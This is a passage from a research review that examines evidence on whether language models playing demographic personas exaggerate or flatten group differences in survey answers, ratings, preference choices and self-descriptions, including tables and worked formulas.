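Several studies appear to contradict this, because they conclude that language models understate the variety of opinion within groups. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) put two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies to GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models, one about abortion law and one about immigrants without legal status. The models gave minority opinions within the simulated groups less often than they should have. The study builds on *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), which found that simulated answers had averages similar to the population's but varied less. The links between people's characteristics and their opinions also often differed from the real ones, and were sometimes reversed.

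Much of the conflict comes from using one word for two errors. Li and colleagues describe too little disagreement within a group (compression), while Chen and colleagues describe too much distance between groups. Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of flattening, but their index rises when a model compresses a group, so the result can't be evidence against compression. One set of answers can contain both errors, as the ratios of simulated to real values in Bang and colleagues' data show.

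| Model | Survey | Gap between parties | Spread within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Five policy issues, online sample | 1.84 | 0.91 |
| Qwen | General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | Federal spending | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| Gemma | Five policy issues, online sample | 1.76 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 |
| Gemma | Federal spending | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Five policy issues, online sample | 2.23 | 0.41 |

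In all seven rows the parties are too far apart and their members too similar.

Li and colleagues' explanation for flattening would also produce exaggeration in some cases. They consider a model that doesn't know a person's view and wants the best chance of matching it. If a share p of the group holds the view and the model gives that answer with probability q, the chance of a match is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

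Whenever p is above one half, this grows with q, so the best strategy is to give the majority answer every time. For a group split 60 to 40, always giving the majority answer succeeds 60% of the time, while reproducing the split succeeds only 52% of the time. The strategy erases minority views in every group and, like a single-answer prompt, exaggerates the difference between two groups whose majorities differ.

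Li and colleagues' strategy is optimal only if the model is rewarded for being right, so it fits later training stages, or a prompt that demands one answer, better than it fits language modelling in general. In their initial training, language models learn to assign high probability to text, and they do this best by reproducing the 60–40 split rather than putting all the probability on the majority answer.

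Some disagreements remain even after separating the two meanings of flattening. Boelaert and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, found that subpopulations differed less in simulated answers than in real ones, the reverse of exaggeration. When Yu and colleagues asked three models for arguments about 16 questions on gender, politics and religion, the arguments took one side on half of the questions regardless of the profile. The age of the models can't fully explain these disagreements, because the small Llama model in Chen and colleagues' benchmark belongs to the same Llama 3.1 series that Li and colleagues tested.

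The question seems to matter more. With the same models and profiles, Suchecki and Florès found the opposite of exaggeration when they asked about interest in politics. Variation due to the profile equalled 10% of the variance in real respondents' answers for Gemini and 5% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 21% for the respondents themselves. About 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", while 55% of real respondents were hardly interested or not at all. Groups can differ little when a model gives almost everyone the same answer, but their answers diverge when the question is close in meaning to something in the profile, as with obedience and following rules.

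This fits the uneven results in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026). Across more than 70,000 pairings of American respondents with World Values Survey questions, adding a persona made little difference on most questions. The large distortions occurred on a few questions and among under-represented groups.

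A workplace survey shows flattening without clear exaggeration. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer questionnaires about work as 100 Lithuanian employees, drawn from a survey of 263, and then changed one line of the profile at a time. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, while real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, and changing gender had almost no effect. Each simulated person used too little of the answer scale, with a standard deviation across their own answers of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for real employees. Real managers also differ from other staff in age and experience, while the simulated ones differed in only one line, so the close match for managers is slightly less reassuring than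 it looks. Still, none of these results resembles the gaps in American political surveys, which is a reason not to assume that an exaggeration factor measured on party or gender roles applies to other subjects.

It is also unresolved whether models exaggerate the effect of country. Chen and colleagues found that country explained too much of the variance in models' answers on nearly every World Values Survey question. Among Suchecki and Florès's European respondents, country accounted for 6.0% of the variance in real answers, compared with 8.7% in Gemini's answers and only 3.7% in GPT-5-mini's. The European profiles also listed 21 personal values, so those models could rely less on nationality. The European result deserves more weight because it used 500 people per country rather than a handful.

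### Opinions and choices between responses

Chen and colleagues note that survey answers are stated opinions, not behaviour. Survey answers are even further removed from preference labels. In a survey, Carol says whether she agrees with a statement. A preference label records which of two texts she would rather receive, and the texts differ in length, tone, accuracy and usefulness as well as in the values they express. A woman who believes abortion is wrong may still prefer a balanced account of the law to a reply that agrees with her. A model could therefore estimate her opinion perfectly and get that choice wrong, or exaggerate her opinion and get it right.

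Surveys and chatbot prompts also cover different subjects. Pollsters write many of their questions to record disagreement over politics, religion or morality, while people also ask chatbots to fix spreadsheets and plan dinners. Differences between groups might shrink on these practical prompts because nothing in the profile is relevant to them. But a model told to answer as a rural churchgoer might equally invent a difference because it has little else to go on. Survey data can't show which happens, because no survey respondent saw the two replies being compared.

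## Comparisons with human raters

Rating studies come closer to preference labelling than surveys do, because people and models judge the same texts. In the most detailed one, *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti and colleagues asked 23 open-weight models to rate how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite work emails are, and how intimate tweets are.

### Raters and profiles

The human ratings come from DEMO, a dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled from earlier rating studies. Occhipinti and colleagues used 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people who had stated their gender, age, race and education. They dropped groups with too few raters, including non-binary and Hispanic people, so the comparisons by race cover only Asian, Black and White raters.

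Each model rated the texts both with and without a profile, which is a line or two at the top of the prompt, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White." The models have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Eleven come in both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. A twelfth has only an instruction-tuned version.

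When given no profile, nearly every model produced ratings closest to those of White raters, and every model produced ratings closest to those of college-educated raters. This is partly an artefact, because a group with several raters per text is easier to match than a group with one. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one rating per group for each text, the closer match to White raters weakened, and in some base models it disappeared. It remained in every instruction-tuned model, though its size is uncertain.

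### Shifts and gaps

A profile that works should shift a model's ratings by as much as the group's ratings differ from the overall average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than average. The Black profile exaggerated this difference by about half, raising the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but the profile of a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039, creating a difference that was almost absent among the human raters. On politeness, Asian raters were 0.027 below average, but the Asian profile raised the models' ratings by 0.029.

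Occhipinti and colleagues correctly report that the Asian profile shifted the model's politeness rating in the wrong direction. But they measure shifts from the model's rating without a profile, and every one of these profiles raised the politeness rating. The White profile raised it by 0.051, more than the Asian profile did, so simulated Asian raters still came out 0.022 below simulated White raters, close to the real gap of 0.026. The politeness gap that reverses is between Black and White raters. Real Black raters found the emails more polite than real White raters did, while simulated Black raters found them less polite than simulated White raters did.

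Subtracting one group's shift from another's gives the gap between the groups. The results below are approximate, since not every group rated every text.

| Task | Gap | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness | Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
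| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Politeness | Women minus men | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy | Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

Instruction-tuned models exaggerate all three offensiveness gaps, in line with the familiar expectation that women and minorities take more offence. The other two tasks don't show this pattern. One gap on each is reversed, the gap between women and men on intimacy is half its real size, and two gaps are close to right. As with the surveys, the size and even the direction of the error depend on the question, so no single correction factor would fix all nine gaps.

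These differences are small. A gap of 0.07 is just over a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. The offensiveness ratings also came from only 251 people. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, the gap between 125 women and 125 men has a standard error of about 0.02. The real gender gap could then be a few hundredths in either direction, and the simulated gap of 0.043 is just outside that range. The gaps by race are probably less certain, because the dataset has fewer ratings from Black and Asian people.

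### Why profiles help base models

Profiles improved the match with the named group's real ratings, as measured by the earth mover's score, for 10 of the 11 base models, and the average match improved for every group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, profiles improved the match for five, worsened it for five and made no difference for two, with an average effect close to zero.

That average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Profiles moved instruction-tuned models closer to White raters, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They moved the models further from Asian raters, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black raters, for whom the score fell by 0.033. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, although the loss for people with graduate degrees doesn't fit that description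 well.

Averaging over tasks hides more of the harm. Profiles did not lower the score for any minority group on politeness, but on offensiveness they lowered it by 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women. Moving a third of the model's probability one step further from the group's real ratings would lower the score by roughly 0.087.

Each model's rating without a profile mostly explains this. Suppose Black raters give a comment an average of 0.35 and everyone else gives it about 0.30. A base model without a profile gives it 0.50, and any profile lowers that to 0.46. This brings the model closer to every group, though the profile adds no correct information about any of them. An instruction-tuned model gives the comment 0.33 without a profile and 0.41 with the Black profile. The increase is in the right direction, but the error for Black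 raters grows from 0.02 to 0.06.

The real results follow this pattern. Base models overrated offensiveness, and most profiles lowered their ratings. Instruction-tuned models were already closer to people, and several profiles raised their ratings. Across models and profiles, the upward shift in ratings had a correlation of −0.93 with the change in how well they matched human ratings. On politeness, the models started too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so profiles that raised the rating tended to improve the match. Yet only 5 of 11 profiles moved the rating in the direction that the group actually differed.

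If a model improves when given a profile, that is therefore weak evidence that it understands the group. The base models improved with profiles for every group, but they too reversed the politeness gap between Black and White raters.

Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model tests the effect of instruction tuning well, since the family and size stay fixed, but the versions also differ in how they spread probability over the five ratings. Base models spread it almost evenly, at 92% of the maximum possible entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread), while instruction-tuned models reached 27%. A nearly even spread gives an average close to 0.5 for any comment, which may be why base models overrated offensiveness. The comparison therefore shows that instruction-tuned models respond to profiles differently, but part of the base models' advantage comes from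 having a larger general error to correct.

Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interview-style prompt in which the model states its identity in the first person. Results for base models hardly changed. For instruction-tuned models, the profile worsened the match for all 16 groups, including White raters and men. The profile therefore worsened the match for Black raters under both prompts, but improved it for majority groups only under the original one. Larger models matched people better overall, but they gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did.

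### Choices between designs

Choosing between two things is closer to preference labelling than rating one thing is. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) compared real and simulated choices between designs, such as app screens, layouts or wordings. They took 29 preference tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, a commercial platform for user research, in which 2,073 people completed 78 choice tasks. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same images and instructions.

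Kuric and colleagues used two kinds of persona. In one, the prompt described the whole audience, including its mix of ages, education and personality types, and the model produced answers for 20 participants at a time. In the other, the model played one participant per conversation, as it would when producing persona-conditioned labels.

Kuric and colleagues found that the audience prompt made people's choices look slightly too evenly divided, while the single personas were nearly unanimous. They measured this with normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone chooses the same design. The average was 0.86 for real participants, 0.93 for the audience prompt and 0.28 for single personas. With two designs, those values correspond to splits of about 72–28, 65–35 and 95–5.

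Single personas also produced an overall distribution of choices that differed significantly from the real one in 91% of tasks, compared with 44% for the audience prompt. The audience prompt's top choice matched the real favourite in only 53% of tasks. With the newer GPT-5.2 it matched in 65%, but Kuric and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement.

The near-unanimity could come from the single-answer format, which can turn a 72% preference into a unanimous one. In the audience version, neither lowering the randomness of the model's answers nor removing the details from the audience description made a difference. Kuric and colleagues conclude that detailed personas don't help, but they varied the detail only in the audience prompt, so the conclusion may not hold for single personas.

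There are other reasons for caution. When a test had not targeted a particular kind of user, the researchers filled in the personas from general population statistics, so a simulated participant did not always correspond to a real one. All three authors work for UXtweak, which sells research with real people, and the data are confidential. Most importantly for group stereotypes, Kuric and colleagues did not compare choices by demographic group. Their result is evidence of compression across a whole audience, but it does not show whether simulated women and men differed more than real ones.

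### Choices between chatbot responses

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test on real choices between chatbot responses. For each of about 1,000 comparisons from PRISM, they gave a model the participant's profile, the prompt and two responses. The profile listed nine attributes, including age, sex, education and religion. GPT-4, the best of four models on this task, picked the response the participant had rated higher in 72.8% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

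Most of that accuracy had little to do with the profile, since it was still 68.5% without one. (A caption attributes this comparison to another model, Command R+, but the figure with profiles matches GPT-4's.) In another test, GPT-4 was correct 72.7% of the time whether it was given only the person's religion or all nine attributes. Dong and colleagues explain that one response was often so much better than the other that the profile hardly mattered. A stereotype is also unlikely to change the label in such pairs. Any distortion would appear mainly in close pairs, and an overall average would dilute it.

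GPT-4 was more accurate when it reported high confidence. It did so on 120 of the PRISM comparisons and got 90% of them right. When the profile gave only the person's religion, it was still highly confident on 92 comparisons and got 88% of them right. Its confidence probably depended more on obvious differences in quality than on knowledge of the person.

In a separate test on survey questions, Dong and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess people's answers from the same kind of profile. The majority answer from three workers was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. This suggests the profiles contained too little information for anyone to do much better. The comparison doesn't show whether the workers and the model relied on stereotypes, or how much their guesses exaggerated differences between groups.

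The agreement rate can't settle that either. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer response A. A model that always gives the group's majority choice is right 60% of the time but exaggerates the gap between the groups. A second model could reproduce the gap exactly by picking A for 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, yet have the same accuracy because it gets only 60% of the individuals in each group right. Reward models trained on these two sets of labels would learn very different things about the groups.

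PRISM-X followed with a harder version of the test, in which GPT-4o played a real participant, read that person's conversations with four assistants and ranked the assistants. The profile was much more detailed than a list of demographics, as it included what the participant had written about their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the assistants before ranking them, it matched the participant's favourite 32.3% of the time.

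Kirk and colleagues identified the direction of one error: GPT-4o favored the first conversation in its prompt over the last. It ranked the first best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0% of the time, although the order was random. When GPT-4o had held the conversations itself, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last conversation.

Position bias could hide exaggeration. If a third of the simulated choices depend only on position, those choices show no gap between groups on average. A 30-point gap in the remaining choices then shrinks to 20 points overall, and could match a real 20-point gap by accident. Researchers measuring group gaps in simulated choices should therefore present each pair in both orders and check whether the choice changes.

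### The missing comparison

The most important test for persona-conditioned labels would have a model choose between chatbot responses while playing members of different groups, then compare the gap between groups in its choices with the gap in real members' choices. A search of preprints, including work on PRISM, found no such study. PRISM-X comes closest, but its main comparisons are at the level of individuals and the whole sample. The claim that simulated choices between chatbot responses exaggerate group differences therefore rests on evidence from surveys and ratings of other kinds of text.

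Developers already produce simulated ratings that could be compared with human ones. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used GPT-4o to play 1,500 PRISM participants and produce about 110,000 preference labels, with 50 simulated users judging each pair of responses. PRISM does not have judgments from a matching group of 50 real people for each pair.

Human ratings for this comparison also exist, though in a different form. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 participants, all from the first turn of a conversation, when up to four models answered the same prompt. A researcher could have a model play each participant and choose among the responses that participant rated. The real and simulated participants would then judge the same responses, so any difference in the topics that groups raise would affect both sides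 equally.

Different participants mostly rated different texts, so the group gap would then have to be measured on features of the responses. For instance, a study could measure how much more often religious participants than secular ones prefer the response that gives moral advice, and test whether that difference is larger in the simulation. Some features might be too rare to study in the original PRISM responses, which are short because the developers asked the models to stay under 50 words.

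A first attempt might need no new data, because Kirk and colleagues released the real and simulated PRISM-X judgements together. But these cover only 530 people from 52 countries, so many groups would be small. The four assistants were also versions of Llama that differed in how they adapted to users. Kirk and colleagues did not design them to express different values. If the group gap in those rankings were small, that would be weak evidence that the same simulated users would choose fairly between two answers about, for example, forgiving a brother.

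## Audits of what simulated group members write

Simulated users often write text as well as choose between responses. A developer can ask the persona to give a reason before choosing, so the reason is in the model's context when it makes the choice. In PERSONA, GPT-4 criticises a response from the persona's point of view and then rewrites it, and the rewrite becomes the preferred response. If critiques on behalf of Black users often mention heritage and resilience, those themes can pass into the rewrites, and a reward model can learn that Black users like them. Audits of free text check for such themes in the posts, self-descriptions and opinions that models write as members of a group.

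### Measuring caricature without human answers

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) aimed to detect caricature without collecting human answers. They had GPT-4 write as 15 personas, covering five races or ethnicities, three genders, three political leanings, three ages and a plain "person". In one setting the model wrote forum comments, such as one by a nonbinary person about computers and electronics. In another it answered open-ended versions of opinion survey questions. They generated 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

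The method compares these texts with two defaults. In the default-persona text, the model simulates a "person" commenting on computers and electronics, and in the default-topic text, it simulates a nonbinary person commenting on no particular subject.

The test of individuation measures whether the nonbinary person's texts differ from the default persona's. A classifier trains on 80% of the texts to tell the two sets apart, and its accuracy on the other 20% is the score. If the score is 50%, which is chance, the texts can't be a caricature because nothing distinguishes them from the default persona's. Every persona scored above chance, and above 95% in the interview setting, so the test ruled out caricature in almost no cases.

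The test of exaggeration asks whether the texts are more about the persona than about the topic. Cheng and colleagues find the words that separate the two defaults, such as words about identity on one side and words about laptops on the other. They turn each word into a vector by averaging over the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average topic word from the average persona word gives a direction that runs from topic to persona. They then measure how closely each set of texts points in that direction, and rescale:

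$$E = \frac{c_{\text{group, topic}} - c_{\text{person, topic}}}{c_{\text{group, no topic}} - c_{\text{person, topic}}}$$

Here c is the average cosine similarity with the direction, which is higher when two vectors align more closely. If "person" texts on computers have a similarity of −0.1, nonbinary texts on no topic 0.3, and nonbinary texts on computers 0.1, the score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A score of 0 means that nonbinary texts on computers match "person" texts on computers on this measure, and a score of 1 means that they match nonbinary texts on no topic.

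In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores, and the man and woman personas had the lowest. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships produced more caricature than specific ones. The score fell as Cheng and colleagues narrowed the topic of health in steps. This is mildly reassuring for preference labels, because people usually ask chatbots something specific. A question about a brother who won't come to a birthday should produce less caricature than the single word "relationships".

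The score has no human baseline, so it can't show whether a simulated group gap is larger than the real one. Real nonbinary people might also mention their identity more than others do when they write about computers. The score can also miss stereotypes. When asked to write a woman's comment without a set topic, GPT-4 praised a new vacuum cleaner. The woman persona's comments on set topics contained other gender stereotypes, but the persona still scored low.

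### Words that mark a group

Myra Cheng also led an earlier study that did use human texts, *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." and collected 2,700 descriptions of people from 15 combinations of race and gender. Linguists call a category marked when speakers tend to name it explicitly, as in "female doctor", and unmarked when they take it for granted. Cheng and colleagues treat White people and men as the unmarked groups and look for words that distinguish the other groups from them.

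Suppose "heritage" occurs a times in the n words of the Asian descriptions and b times in the m words of the White ones. Leaving out one refinement, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\ln\frac{a}{n-a} - \ln\frac{b}{m-b}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}}}$$

The numerator compares the odds of meeting the word in each set, and the denominator accounts for chance variation. With 10,000 words in each set, 40 uses against 5 give a z of 4.4, above the threshold of 1.96, while 12 uses against 8 give 0.9. The refinement adds counts from the rest of the texts to both sides, which makes the result more stable for rare words. To mark Asian women in particular, a word has to distinguish them from both White personas and men.

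Cheng and colleagues compared the models' descriptions with those that Kambhatla and colleagues had collected from Black and White Americans in 2022. They counted words from published lists of stereotypes about each race. The models' descriptions contained a larger share of these words than people's did, but only flattering ones, such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range.

This count of stereotype words is weak evidence of racial stereotyping on its own. GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of Black stereotypes for White personas than for Black ones, which suggests that it tended to describe everyone as tall and athletic. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer their own method, which needs no list. But that method compares simulated groups with one another, so it can't show whether real groups differ in the same way.

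### Audits of later models

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, ran the marked-words test on human and simulated texts. They asked 126 Americans six open questions about themselves, such as what an average day looks like and which values guide their decisions. In 2025 they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 the same questions while the models played people with the same demographics. The table lists some words that set each group apart, with White texts as the reference.

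| Group | Simulated members | Real members |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, jazz, justice | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, traditions, wisdom | helping, business, festival, native |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | technical, science, lord, god |

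The simulated members write far more about ancestry and food than real members do. Some of the words that distinguished real members also fit stereotypes, such as "math" and "anime" for the Asian participants and "god" for the Hispanic ones. Each of these groups had only 21 to 28 people, so one or two talkative participants could make a word look distinctive of their group.

The comparison also favours the humans in one respect. Each model was given a line such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman". The survey's introduction told people that the study was about how they express their identities, but none of its six questions mentioned race, age or gender. People told to write as a Black woman might also mention race more often. This matters less for preference labels, because a labelling prompt names the persona's groups in the same way, and real users don't think about their race before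 every choice.

The simulated texts were also more positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, one sentiment classifier scored the Hispanic personas' texts 0.81 on average and the Hispanic participants' texts 0.48. A developer who filters labels for hostile language would therefore miss most of these stereotypes.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found compression, which was worse for minority personas. They scored how much the texts within each group differed in meaning. The published scores are higher than the stated formula allows, so only their relative size is informative. When the prompt gave only race, White personas scored 1.68, Black personas 1.39, and Asian, Hispanic and Native personas between 1.10 and 1.19. Every group of real people scored between 1.86 and 1.97. Such sparse prompts inevitably reduce variety, but they alone don't explain the gap between White and minority personas,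 because the prompts for White personas were equally sparse.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) finds similar themes, including "resilience" and "strength" in Black personas, "heritage" and "culture" in non-White personas generally, and a heavy focus on gender in nonbinary ones. Using names and interview-style prompts reduces some of this. *StereoTales* (2026) extends this approach to stories by 23 models in ten languages and has 247 British annotators rate the associations between groups and traits. These ratings measure what the annotators think of an association, not how often it holds among the group's members.

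In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked each of 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, to invent 10,000 user profiles. They used Cramér's V to measure how strongly attributes such as gender and ethnicity were associated with occupation or social class. Larger and newer models were not consistently less biased, and some associations weakened in one release and returned in a later one. The audit matters for pipelines in which a model fills in part of the profile, as GPT-4 did for PERSONA. However, it counts any association as bias, even real ones such as differences in the jobs men and women hold.

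### Members and outsiders

Kambhatla and colleagues found that people used the most stereotypes in their descriptions when they imagined themselves as Black. A model that has learned from text about a group might resemble outsiders imagining themselves as members more than actual members. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4. For each question, they collected answers from members of a group, from outsiders imitating a member, and from a model playing a member. They measured whether the model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

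They used six measures of closeness on each of the four models, which gives 24 comparisons per question. When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the White persona was significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons, the persona with impaired vision in 18, and the nonbinary persona in 16. On two political questions, with 48 comparisons in total, the figures were 32 for the nonbinary persona, 27 each for impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and only 15 for White people. The six measures overlap, so 16 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be.

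Some answers seem unlikely to come from a real group member. When asked about immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the pictures of crowds at the border.

This result also strengthens the worry about PERSONA's human check, that GPT-4 and the paid participants may have agreed on a stereotype.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than group members' answers for nearly every group and measure. Raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, did not restore the variety. At a temperature of 1.4, some of the text was nonsense, and the answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

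### Personas that disagree with their group

One remedy is to give the persona a view that is unusual for its group. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, calculate from survey data that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. They had seven models write statements as personas that combined a group with a stance, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. GPT-4 then judged which side of the issue each statement took, and its judgements closely matched those of human raters.

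| Stances about | Stance only | Group where the stance is common | Group where it is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The percentages are the share of statements that took the stance given in the prompt. Adding a group that usually holds that stance barely changed the share, but adding one that usually doesn't lowered it by 16 percentage points in politics, even though the prompt still stated the stance. So when a persona includes a detail that is atypical of its group, the labels it produces may still match the group instead of the detail.

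When the models did keep to the unusual stance, the text was less of a caricature. Liu and colleagues' exaggeration score, adapted from CoMPosT, fell from 0.146 for expected stances to 0.114 for unusual ones. But they scored only statements that took the requested stance, which leaves out those where the model slipped back to the group's usual view. The benefit across all the text is therefore smaller than the difference between the two scores. The statements with unusual stances also varied slightly less in meaning, at 0.416 compared with 0.431, though the confidence intervals overlap.

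All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may follow an explicit stance more reliably. GPT-3.5, the strongest of the seven, followed the stance at least 98% of the time on race and gender, but on politics its rate fell from 100% to 83.5%. This closer adherence came with by far the least varied text of the seven.

### Women's sadness and Middle Eastern faith

The best evidence on whether models overstate a trait concerns emotion, because researchers could compare the models' answers with what people said they had felt. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) used 7,586 descriptions of events from an international survey and had five models, including GPT-4, name the main emotion that a man or a woman would feel in each event. The models answered "anger" 13,173 times for men and 7,042 times for women, and "sadness" 6,886 times for men and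 10,635 times for women. The events were identical, so only the persona's gender could have caused the difference.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then compared the answers of one model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with the emotions that respondents had reported. When playing a woman, the model correctly labelled 98% of the sad events, but respondents had reported sadness for only 46% of the events it labelled sad, so it named sadness about 2.1 times as often as they had (0.98/0.46). When playing a man, it named sadness about as often as respondents had. It named anger 1.8 times as often as respondents had when playing a man, and 0.6 times as often when playing a woman. For example, one woman had reported anger after a serious argument with someone dear to her, but a smaller Llama model playing a woman answered "sadness".

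The survey had asked respondents to recall an event for each of seven emotions, so by design men and women should report anger and sadness about equally often. The data therefore show that the model gave gender too much weight when it already knew what had happened, though they can't show whether women are sad more often in daily life. Part of the gap may come from the single-answer format. The gap was smallest for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4, and largest in the Llama family.

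The evidence that models exaggerate religion in Middle Eastern personas is weaker. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* lists "faith" and "muslim" among the words that mark these personas, and describes this as conflating Middle Eastern identity with religiosity. These words come from comparing simulated groups with each other. Many Middle Eastern people are religious, so some difference would be accurate. Measuring any excess would require self-descriptions from real Middle Eastern people, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had no Middle Eastern category in their sample. Exaggeration is a reasonable suspicion, but its size is unknown.

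### From wording to choice

A model can use stereotyped wording without changing which response it picks. A model playing the churchgoing Carol might begin its reason with her faith and still choose the response that advises leaving her brother alone. This fits Wang and colleagues' results, in which models resembled outsiders when they wrote about identity or politics, but not when they judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote a message more positively. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how little the persona changed the answers on these narrower tasks. Occhipinti and colleagues did find that profiles distorted one narrow judgement, ratings of offensiveness, but only slightly.

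A model can also give a bland reason for a stereotyped choice. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's explanation can leave out parts of the prompt that consistently affect its answer. For example, a model might cite practicality for a choice it made because the profile contained the word "church". Auditing the stated reasons would miss this, but swapping the profile and checking whether the choice changes would catch it.

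A researcher could also test the effect of the wording directly by deleting the stereotyped phrases from the reason, keeping the profile and both responses fixed, and counting how many choices change. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) detects mentions of a persona's country in self-introductions by matching keywords such as the country's cities and well-known cultural markers, and the same method would find stereotyped phrases in reasons and critiques with little effort.

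When the model writes the responses, their wording matters regardless of what the persona would have chosen. In PERSONA, any stereotyped phrase in the rewritten response counts as something the user likes. The ban on naming the persona's attributes should exclude "as a Black woman" but would allow stereotyped words such as "resilience".

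## Experiments on why identity cues produce stereotyped answers

When a model exaggerates a group difference, the remedy depends on the cause. The model might give too much weight to whatever distinguishes a group from other groups. It might have learned from text that describes groups in a skewed way. Instruction tuning might have amplified the difference, or the prompt might have led the model to treat the person's group as relevant to the answer. These explanations can all be true at once, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

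### Overweighting what is distinctive

The first explanation comes from research on people. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) treats a stereotype as a distortion of memory. When people think about a group, they most easily recall the traits that are more common in it than in some comparison group, so they overestimate how common those traits are. For example, people think of Floridians as old. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, but that is the age group in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States.

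In one version of their model, p is the true share of a group that has some trait or gives some answer, and q is the share in the comparison group. The believed share of answer t is

$$\frac{p_t\,(p_t/q_t)^{\theta}}{\sum_s p_s\,(p_s/q_s)^{\theta}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The exponent θ sets how strongly distinctiveness distorts the belief, and at θ = 0 the belief is accurate.

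Suppose that 30% of rural women and 20% of urban women prefer response A to response B, and that θ is 1. For rural women, A has a weight of 0.3 × (0.3/0.2) = 0.45, and B has a weight of 0.7 × (0.7/0.8) = 0.61. The believed share for A is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.61), or about 42%. The same calculation for urban women gives about 13%. The believed gap between the two groups is therefore about 30 percentage points, compared with a real gap of 10.

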